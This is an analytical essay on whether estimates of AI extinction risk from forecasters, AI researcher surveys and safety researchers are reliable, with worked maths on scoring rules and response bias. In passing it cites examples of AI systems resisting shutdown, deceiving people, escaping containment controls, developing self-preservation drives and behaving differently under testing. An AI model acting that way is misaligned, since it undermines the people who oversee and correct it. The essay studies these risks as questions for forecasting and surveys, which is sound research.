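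A good record on familiar questions is not enough reason to trust someone's forecast of an unprecedented event. If a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody would believe her on the strength of that record. Forecasts for 2100 also take too long to score. Researchers have tried to avoid the wait by rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's answers, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that when there is little evidence, people will stay close to estimates already published.

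Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reposted their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in 2026, when p(doom) had become a common subject of public debate. In a new preface, they write that current estimates are "no more rigorous" than those of 2024. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a Forecasting Research Institute panel that makes predictions about AI.

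Their case is strongest on theory, because nobody has observations like the astronomers' for conditions such as Carlsmith's. Their claim about track records is mathematical, so it can be checked.

### Two forecasters and a floor of 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that she says 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. F is the better forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many predictions it would take to give F a 95% chance of getting the better score.

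Their answer is on the order of a trillion with the Brier score and a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. They conclude that systematic overestimation of very small risks is "simply empirically undetectable". They worked only with orders of magnitude, and filling in the constants raises the figures to roughly 2 trillion and 2 billion.

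Most of this difficulty arises because F and G forecast different events, so luck in how those events turn out can far outweigh the tiny difference in skill. In a forecasting contest, people usually answer the same questions. Suppose F and G do too, and let *p* be the true probability of an event, *g* the lowest probability G will give, and *x* the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

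Whenever *p* is at least *g*, the two give the same forecast and get the same score, so the event drops out of the comparison. When *p* is below *g*, F's lead is G's Brier score minus her own:

(g − x)² − (p − x)² = (g − p)(g + p − 2x)

The outcome *x* averages *p*, so this lead averages (g − p)². Adding it up over the values of *p* from 0 to *g* gives F's average lead per event:

∫₀ᵍ (g − p)² dp = g³/3

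Luck still matters on the events where they differ. F's lead is 2(g − p) smaller if the event happens than if it doesn't, and an outcome with a small probability *p* has a variance of about *p*. The variance of F's lead per event is therefore about:

∫₀ᵍ 4(g − p)² p dp = g⁴/3

After N events, F's total lead averages Ng³/3, with a standard deviation of √(Ng⁴/3). If the total roughly follows a bell curve, F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the average is z = 1.645 standard deviations above zero:

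Ng³/3 = z√(Ng⁴/3), which gives N = 3z²/g²

If G's floor is 1%, N is about 81,000 with the Brier score. That is far fewer than a trillion, but still far more questions than any person will answer. Tetlock's 284 experts together took two decades to give a similar number of probabilities. N is higher with the logarithmic score, at about 4z²/g², or 108,000. If G's floor were 0.1%, N would be about 8 million with the Brier score.

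Only about 800 of the 81,000 events would have a true probability below 1%, and only about four of those would happen. The bell curve is a rough approximation when so few of these events happen, so the figure of 81,000 is also rough. Someone who could pick out the rare events in advance would need to ask only about those, which would reduce the number of questions to 3z²/g, or about 800.

Asking forecasters eight hundred questions about unlikely floods, bank failures or power cuts would be a lot of work, but it is feasible, and could in principle reveal whether they overestimate small risks, provided the events were mostly independent of each other. It couldn't show that someone who is good at forecasting rare floods is also good at forecasting AI extinction. The calculation therefore weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about scoring much more than their objection about past cases.

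### Replies to the argument

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that if forecasts of AI risk are so unreliable, the two can't be confident in their own view that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. The reader is right that unreliable forecasts are no reason to think the risk is low. But Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want governments to restrict others' freedom. This principle concerns what governments may do when they don't know the risk, so someone could accept it while believing that the risk is 10%.

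They also argue that scoring rules push estimates upward. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, so they think a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should report the higher end. But if she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, her probability that the event will happen is the average, about 5%, and she isn't exaggerating if she reports it. Under the Brier score, which has no infinite penalty, someone who rounded every risk below 1% down to zero would be harder to detect than G, because F would need about 9z²/g² shared events, or 240,000, to outscore her. Tetlock and colleagues found the same with their 25-year forecasts, where all the rounding to zero had little effect on the Brier scores.

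Another reply is that a probability can be reasonable without a validated model behind it. A company deciding whether to settle a lawsuit has to judge its chance of winning, even if no court has heard a similar case. Governments have to make such judgments about AI too, since spending nothing on a risk makes sense only if the risk is small or the money wouldn't help. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this. They mention the blogger Scott Alexander's defence of probabilities for unique events and say their objection is that the AI numbers are poorly justified. The reply shows that a person may form an estimate and act on it, but it doesn't give others a reason to adopt that estimate. They would need grounds for thinking the person's judgment is better than their own, and these usually come from a track record.

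A more promising reply is that earlier events can test the reasoning behind an estimate. Suppose one researcher believes that AI systems resist shutdown more as they become more capable, and gives an 80% chance that next year's models will resist more often in a certain test. A sceptic gives a 20% chance. If the models do resist more often, the evidence favours the researcher's view by four to one, and a reader who had thought the two views equally likely should now give hers an 80% chance of being right. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought agree on such tests in advance and stake their reputations on the results.

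A test result can help a reader decide whether to believe the researcher or the sceptic only if the two made different predictions about it. If both gave the result an 80% chance, it would not help, even if the researcher put the chance of extinction at 30% and the sceptic put it at 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that success in predicting AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting further milestones, but they warn that the milestones may mean little. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought the definition was too weak to matter for policy.

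### What a useful partial track record would contain

Open Philanthropy looked for lessons in old long-range forecasts and found that many were too vague to score. For example, forecasters in 1964 expected automation to advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and nobody can say whether they were right. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. Even the clear forecasts rarely included probabilities, and there was usually no simple method, such as extending a trend, to compare them with.

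A better record would start with written probabilities for events that have a date and an agreed test. Everyone should answer the same questions, because this removes most of the luck from the comparison, as the calculation about F and G shows. The forecasts should also be compared with a simple trend, since anyone can extend a line on a graph without knowing anything about AI.

The questions should cover as much of the extinction argument as possible. Besides benchmark scores, forecasters could predict how often models will deceive people in ordinary use, where there is no test for the models to recognise, or how often systems will get past the controls meant to contain them. They could also predict whether a company will delay a release after a serious incident and whether its government will intervene. These last two questions would give forecasters some practice at predicting how institutions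 behave, which benchmarks can't provide.

Some of the questions should be about events that forecasters consider very unlikely. The Good Judgment Project, the tournament team that recruited the original superforecasters, mostly answered questions about events less than a year away. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. A good record on such questions is very weak evidence that someone can tell a risk of 0.4% from one of 4%.

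Forecasters should also say what they assume about safety measures. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact assuming nobody tries to deflect it, but AI risk has no such baseline because the companies that build the systems also work on controlling them. Forecasters could give two probabilities, one assuming governments adopt a particular measure and one assuming they don't. Only one of the two could ever be scored, but giving both would keep readers from taking a low probability that depends on strict regulation as a reason not to regulate.

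Forecasts can be checked for consistency before the outcome is known. If a forecaster gives nuclear war a 1% chance each year and treats the years as independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Tetlock and colleagues warn that people often underestimate how quickly such risks add up. Someone who says 1% for each year and also 1% for the century has made a mistake. The same check works on estimates of AI extinction risk for different dates.

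It is uncertain how far a good forecasting record would carry over to questions it doesn't cover. The people in Tetlock's original study who did best on short-term forecasts also did better on longer-term ones and on subjects outside their own fields, according to a summary of his book by CXO Advisory, an investment research site. That is some reason to trust a good forecaster a little beyond her record. But the longer-term forecasts mostly looked no more than five years ahead, and they concerned elections and changes in economies and borders, all of which had happened many times before.

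## Published AI researchers as the expert pool

When a news report says experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or 10%, the number often comes from a survey of people who publish AI research. These researchers know the technology firsthand. They are also easy to identify, because conferences and journals print authors' names, and a survey organiser who invites every listed author can't pick people for their opinions. Grace and colleagues argue that researchers' familiarity with AI and the pace of its past progress puts them "among the best-positioned" to make informed guesses about its future.

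The main objection, made by Karnofsky, is that building AI systems is a different job from forecasting their effects on the world. Reviewers at machine learning conferences assess whether a method works or a result is new, not whether the author can judge how governments would respond to a system that had escaped control. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents may lack knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect AI, and write that the predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth". Many researchers have also had little contact with the concepts of AI safety, although respondents to the survey reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) rated their own familiarity as moderate on average.

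Published researchers are a self-selected group too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of them may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who expect AI to end in disaster may never enter the field, or may leave it.

Grace and colleagues also collected forecasts that could give researchers a partial track record. In 2023 they asked when AI would be able to do 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. Respondents gave all but six at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

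### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports a poll that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom conducted in 2012 and 2013. They asked four groups about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents assumed that such machines would exist one day and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being an existential catastrophe.

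| Group | Replies | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |

The average over all respondents was 18%, more than twice the figure for the most cited authors, because people from the conferences on artificial general intelligence sent in 72 of the 170 replies. Counting each group equally would have given 14%. The groups agreed much more closely on dates, with median years for a 50% chance of such machines ranging from 2040 to 2050.

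People who travel to a conference on artificial general intelligence probably already believe that someone will build it and that it matters. They have probably also thought about it more than the average member of a national AI society. We can't tell from Müller and Bostrom's numbers whether the 24% is due to that prior belief or to the extra thought, but the numbers do show how much an organiser can change the reported opinion of "AI experts" by choosing which groups to survey.

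### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts chose experts by a more mechanical rule, inviting everyone who had recently published at certain venues and whose address it could find. Its 2016 survey had 352 respondents. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that their median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction as the example, was 5%. In 2022, AI Impacts contacted authors from two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 17% of them took part, or 738 people. In 2023, it added three more conferences and a journal and got 2,778 respondents, a 15% response rate. Authors from the original two conferences gave answers very similar to those of the full sample.

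Results from this population vary between teams. Grace and colleagues mention another team's 2019 survey, in which 524 authors from the same two conferences gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of only 2%.

The 2023 respondents were asked about extinction twice. All of them first divided 100% probability among five outcomes, much as Müller and Bostrom's respondents had done. They were told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" existed, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median for extremely bad outcomes was again 5%, and the mean was 9%.

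Each respondent then received, at random, one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause or period specified.

| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances", no date | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no date | 661 | 10% | 51% |
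| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) points out that answers to the general question, in the first row, ranged from 0% to 100%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%, far above the median. A writer can therefore truthfully report either the 5% median or the 16% mean as the researchers' estimate.

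AI Impacts also asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3% described this as a particular interest. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends their methods and reports that those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole group. People who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. This could mean that the arguments for extinction risk become more convincing on closer study, or that people who already find them convincing study them more.

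For the fourth survey, in December 2024, AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10%). It removed people it had invited by mistake and published the remaining answers in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median answer to the general extinction question had doubled from 5% to 10%, but opinion changed much less, according to Portfolio's account of the results. The mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10%, across all three versions of the question, rose from about 47% to 51%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers like 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few percent of respondents change their answers.

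### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts asks many of its questions in more than one form. In 2023, it asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the chance of its arrival within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away.

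Changing the description of the event made an even bigger difference. With both forms of the question combined, researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but a 50% chance of "full automation of labor" only by 2116. High-level machine intelligence means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labor means that they can do every occupation better and more cheaply. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should also beat them at surgery. The gap remained in the fourth survey, where the dates were 2042 and 2098.

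Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the difference. One possible cause is the preceding questions. Respondents who estimated full automation had just considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. This may have brought to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" did not. Slow adoption wouldn't explain the difference, because both questions told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised that possibility in *AI Impacts Survey*, when he asked whether researchers expect people to have machines that do everything better and leave them idle for generations.

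AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the people in the two groups can't explain a gap this large. The two forecasts are 69 years apart, so at least one will be wrong by more than 34 years, whatever the true date is.

People with a settled opinion about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive would give roughly the same answer however the question was asked. Many respondents apparently worked out an answer on the spot, using whatever the question made them think of, which is unsurprising since only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about the subject. Such answers still carry some information. A researcher may sincerely believe that a disaster is unlikely but possible without having a particular number in mind, and will give a number only because the survey requires one. The surveys are therefore better evidence that many AI researchers take the risk seriously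 than that they think it is 5%.

Answers to the extinction questions seem more consistent, since every version in 2023 had a median of 5% or 10%. AI Impacts treats this as a sign that the result doesn't depend on the wording. But these answers aren't fully consistent either. Extinction because people can't control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more probable than the whole category. Yet the median for loss of control was 10%, and the median for AI advances in general was 5%. The means are also odd. Respondents gave extremely bad outcomes an average of 9% when they assumed that machines would outperform people at everything, and 16.2% when they answered the general question without that assumption. In the first case they had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have lowered the figure for the worst one.

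The three extinction questions also closely resemble one another, so agreement between them can't show how a very different format would affect the answers. The organisers of the 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament tested such a format on college graduates. They gave some of the graduates examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the risk in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those from the ordinary question.

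AI Impacts replies that a researcher who believed the risk was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, and would be unlikely to write 5%. It adds that the effect has appeared only once, and that researchers who have thought more about AI's social impacts, and so have probably come across other small risks, don't give lower estimates. The point about rounding assumes that the researcher has a tiny number in mind before answering. If she forms the number while answering, an empty box followed by a percent sign could easily lead her to 5%. AI Impacts could test this by giving half of its next respondents the lightning example.

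Some survey organisers ask whether a disaster is plausible instead of asking for a probability. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists that Grace and colleagues cite, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll is small, and "plausible" is hard to interpret because one person might use it for anything above a 1% chance and another only for what she expects to happen.

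### Likelihood and priority

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a team at University College London, think that asking researchers for probabilities of catastrophe is the wrong approach. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they asked a more open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of an online repository since 2020. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and analysed 4,260 responses.

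Only 3% of respondents named existential risk. Related worries included keeping AI aligned with human values or under control (4%) and people losing their power to act (1%). Together, the three categories cover at most about 8% of respondents, since some answers may fall into more than one. The most common worry was malicious use, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Respondents were optimistic overall, and just 9% thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits.

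This is compatible with a median extinction risk of 5%, because the two surveys measured different things. AI Impacts asked how likely a disaster is, whereas O'Donovan and colleagues asked which concern comes first. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which she can already see happening. Similarly, someone can worry more about a house fire that she thinks very unlikely than about a leaking roof that she fully expects.

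AI Impacts' respondents ranked their concerns in much the same way. In the fourth survey, 83% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said the same of scenarios in which a powerful AI has the wrong goals. In 2023 Grace and colleagues also showed respondents Stuart Russell's argument about systems that do exactly what people ask. More than half called the problem it describes very important or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

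The researchers' priorities still need explaining, because a 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, which few of the other worries on the list could match. Some researchers may give little weight to disasters that seem far off, or think that nobody can do much about this one. Others may have been picturing a loss of human power in which most people survive. Or many of them may not believe their own 5% in the way they believe that misinformation is a problem. The University College London survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but the last would fit the wording effects.

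The two teams have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts, which they describe as focused on existential risk, treats respondents as if they had privileged access to the future. They think that its questions reveal little about how diverse and uncertain researchers' views are, and leave no room for other ways of thinking about risk. This is fair criticism of anyone who quotes only the median, but less fair to Grace and colleagues, who published the spread of answers, asked about ten kinds of harm besides a catastrophe caused by misdirected AI, and stressed how much respondents disagreed.

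AI Impacts criticizes the London team (O'Donovan and colleagues) for getting a response rate of 4%, against its own 15%, and for reporting no attempt to reduce or measure the bias this could cause. It also says that the team wasn't transparent about how it chose its population, and that it threw out a fifth of the completed surveys. The two response rates aren't comparable, because the 15% counts everyone who answered anything, while the 4% counts only the responses that the London team analysed. Among people who reached the end, the rates were 14% for AI Impacts and about 5% for the London team. The London team also describes how it drew its sample, and says it kept only completed surveys from people who had ticked a consent form. The complaint about bias is stronger, because the team paid nobody to take part and acknowledges that people who like answering such questions may not be typical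 of AI researchers.

### The researchers who didn't answer

Most of the researchers whom either team invited did not respond, and their views could greatly change the results. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave an extinction-level disaster at least a 10% chance. Suppose the share is 40%, and 15% of those invited respond. The share of everyone invited who give such a disaster at least a 10% chance could then be anywhere from 0.15 × 0.40 = 6%, if no nonrespondents do, to 6% + 85% = 91%, if all of them do.

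Neither extreme is believable, but worried researchers may well be keener to answer. Let *w* be the share of worried researchers among everyone invited, *s* their share among respondents, and *k* how many times as likely they are to respond as the others. For every *kw* worried people who answer, 1 − *w* others do, so:

s = kw / (kw + 1 − w), which gives w = s / (s + k(1 − s))

With *s* at 40% and *k* at 2, *w* is 0.4 / (0.4 + 1.2), or 25%. If worried researchers were twice as likely to respond as the others, with response rates of 24% and 12%, a true share of 25% would appear as 40% in the survey. For the true share to be as low as 10%, worried researchers would have to be six times as likely to respond. If they were instead half as likely to respond, the true share would be 57%.

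Response bias could shift the median more easily. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. If these researchers were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as the others, they would make up only half of those invited, and any stronger bias would put the true median below 5%.

People who choose to engage with a subject can differ greatly from those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an audience at Harvard University that answered a slightly modified version of AI Impacts' general question before the event. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' mean. The two groups also had different backgrounds and answered more than two years apart, so self-selection may not explain the whole difference.

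AI Impacts tries to avoid this kind of bias by hiding the topic. Its 2023 invitation described the survey as being about "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It also offered payment, typically $50, to give people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see at most the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them.

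The organisers also looked up what they could about people who hadn't responded. Women were about two-thirds as likely as the average researcher to take part, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but women made up only about a tenth of the population. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher estimates of the risk, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the overall estimate.

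These checks make a large bias less likely, but they compare only people's backgrounds. The best evidence on whether researchers who didn't respond hold different opinions is the 5% median among respondents who had hardly thought about the subject. Those respondents are unlikely to have taken part because they were worried about extinction. So if worried researchers did respond 1.4 times as readily, committed campaigners can't be the main reason.

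Another kind of bias could survive this test. A researcher who considers all long-range forecasts worthless might ignore the invitation regardless of how much she had thought about extinction, and her answer might have been close to zero. In the fourth survey, AI Impacts invited people to say why they were declining, but only 12 did. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they expected such research to do harm and wanted to prevent it. A better test, which AI Impacts suggests, would be to pay some researchers much more than $50. If the extra money brought in people who would otherwise not have responded, their answers would show whether the nonresponding majority tends to give higher or lower estimates.

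The possible range is even wider for the University College London survey. About 4% of the invited researchers are in the final data, and 3% of those named existential risk, so the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 96%. But a ratio like those above would matter less here. If researchers whose main worry is extinction were half as likely to respond as the others, their true share would still be only about 6%.

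### Who counts as a published researcher

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, defined the pool more broadly. For a 2025 report, it surveyed 1,013 US-based "AI experts" drawn from authors and speakers at AI conferences. Speaking at a conference is a looser test than publishing at NeurIPS because it includes people who work on the business or ethics of AI. Of the experts surveyed, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the American public.

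In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its members, and 475 took part. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of them thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Neither this result nor Pew's is an estimate of extinction risk. Someone can expect AI to do good on the whole and still fear a small chance of disaster, and people who doubt current approaches may expect other approaches to work.

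The London team's pool is broader than AI Impacts' because it includes engineers who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. About 75% of its respondents said their job mostly involved AI. Saeri and colleagues instead chose people for their work on AI's harms. Their definition adds people who have studied the dangers, but loses the main advantage of a list of authors, which is that it includes people regardless of their interest in the dangers.

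The companies that build the most advanced systems have been publishing less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its lists of authors, so its surveys probably underrepresent the people who work on those systems, as Portfolio notes. In the London survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. This gap matters if the main reason to survey AI researchers is their direct knowledge of the technology, because the surveys are missing many of those who know the newest systems best.

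## AI safety researchers and laboratory staff as the expert pool

Surveys of published AI researchers mostly reach people who have thought little about extinction, and miss many who work on the newest systems. AI safety researchers have thought about extinction more than almost anyone else, and staff at the leading AI companies use the newest systems every day. Both groups therefore seem better qualified than the average published AI researcher. But many safety researchers chose their work because they already feared AI, and many company employees own shares whose value depends partly on what people believe about AI.

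### People who were worried before they began

Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 20% has much more reason to make a career of studying it than someone who puts it at one in a million, so most of the people who have studied the question longest were already worried when they started. Their average estimate would be high even if years of study had changed nobody's mind. Yet ignoring them would leave the question to people who have hardly studied it.

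AI Impacts' 2023 survey gives a rough idea of how much this selection could do on its own. On the general question about extinction or severe disempowerment, 47% of the researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and the mean of all the answers was 16.2%. If the other 53% gave 2% on average, the mean among the more worried 47% was:

(16.2 − 0.53 × 2) / 0.47 ≈ 32%

If the others averaged 5%, the more worried group would average 29%. If a safety field hired at random from that group and taught its recruits nothing, its members would put the risk at about 30% on average. The attendees of the 2026 summit of AI safety leaders gave 34%, although they answered a somewhat different question. Safety researchers' high average is therefore not evidence that they learned about the risk from their work, though they may well have learned a great deal.

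A sceptic might compare AI safety researchers with theologians. Most theologians believe in God and know the arguments for God's existence better than most people do, but an atheist has little reason to defer to them, because few people take up theology without already believing. The comparison fails for claims that safety researchers can test by experiment, such as whether a model resists being switched off or behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, because the results might contradict what they believe. It works better for claims about superintelligence, which nobody can test yet.

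In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field compares doubts about AI safety to doubts about climate science. Many climate scientists are worried about warming, and few people think this disqualifies them. But climate science reached its main result before many people joined the field because of that worry. In 1979 a panel of American scientists led by Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Most people who worked on climate then had come to study weather or oceans, and later scientists could check the estimate against decades of temperature records. AI safety grew out of the fear of advanced AI, and its researchers have no such records to check their estimates against.

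### How high their estimates run

The summit's organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026 and published the answers of the 59 who gave permission. Their median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%. Nobody gave a probability below 5%, whereas half of the AI researchers who answered AI Impacts' general question in 2023 gave 5% or less.

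The attendees also understood the question differently. One put the probability of extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment much more likely. Another didn't count a future without present-day humans as disempowerment, as long as human preferences still had a major influence on it.

Within the safety field, the average risk estimate depends heavily on who answers. In 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, surveyed people who studied the long-term effects of AI at organisations including MIRI, DeepMind and OpenAI. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity had done too little technical safety research, and second because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people replied, and their median answers were 20% and 30%. On the second question, the median was 70% among MIRI's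 staff and 26% among OpenAI's.

At about the same time, another team asked 75 people from a similar population about existential catastrophe due to AI and got a median of only 10%. Its question also covered people misusing AI, so the answers should have been higher than those in Bensinger's survey. Bensinger noted several possible reasons for the gap. Of the respondents who named an employer, 5 of 27 in his survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the other. The other team offered a list of answers, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal. Bensinger's respondents may also have known that he thought the risk was high.

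### Whether learning about AI safety raises concern

Selection would matter less if people reliably became more worried as they learned more. In a survey published in 2025, Field asked participants to rate how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. He also invited about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge, where he did the study.

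The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that someone can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The clusters were not sharply divided. 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

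Those who knew least about safety concepts tended to worry least. Field asked, for example, about scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew the concept at least fairly well, 15% thought we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Other links were weaker. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, which predicts that AI systems will tend to seek self-preservation and power, had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. Squaring that correlation shows that familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in this opinion.

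The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many experts knew the term "instrumental convergence". According to the abstract, only 21% "had heard of" it. A table shows that 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, and that the other 37% knew at least a little about it. The 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or better, so the abstract understates how many had heard of it.

About half of the respondents (51%) expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, so some of those unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence" must have accepted something close to the idea. The term is common in the safety community's writing, so a question about it partly measures who reads that writing.

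The survey is also weak evidence of safety researchers' views. They made up 9% of respondents, which would be about ten people, and most came from a single fellowship. Their average ratings of the nine statements are all multiples of one-seventh (such as 1.57 and 4.29), which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

Field thinks scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises. If so, learning more would make AI researchers more worried. But people who are already worried have a reason to read about AI safety, and people who think the subject is nonsense don't, so the same correlation between familiarity and worry would appear even if reading changed nobody's mind.

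An experiment could test whether studying AI safety makes researchers more worried about extinction or whether worried researchers are more likely to study it. Organisers could recruit AI researchers who know little about safety, pay them all to take a course lasting several weeks, and randomly assign them to study either AI safety or an unrelated subject. The two groups would start out about equally worried, so a clear difference at the end would be the effect of the safety course. A third group should study the best objections to the extinction argument, because a one-sided course can persuade people without making them better informed. The organisers would also have to follow up everyone who dropped out, since sceptics might leave first.

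Field tried something like this on a small scale. He randomly gave each participant one of four short texts: a piece by Stuart Russell on AI alignment, Bill Joy's warning about new technologies in general, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future, or, as a baseline, a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

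He takes this as evidence that the two clusters are settled outlooks. It could also mean that people learn very little from a five-minute excerpt. Only 87 people got past the reading task, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Either way, the result doesn't support his suggestion that unfamiliarity explains much of the scepticism.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of a Harvard audience in March 2026. The audience heard MIRI's president, Nate Soares, talk about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and then heard a moderator put counterarguments to him. Eighty-nine people answered the same questions before and after the event. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates of the risk and none lowered them, with an average rise of 12 percentage points.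 Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

The event had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him. Soares was also one of the study's two authors. Before he spoke, the people who knew most about the subject gave estimates no higher than the newcomers did. This is only weak evidence against the idea that studying the subject makes people more concerned, because newcomers who weren't worried probably didn't attend.

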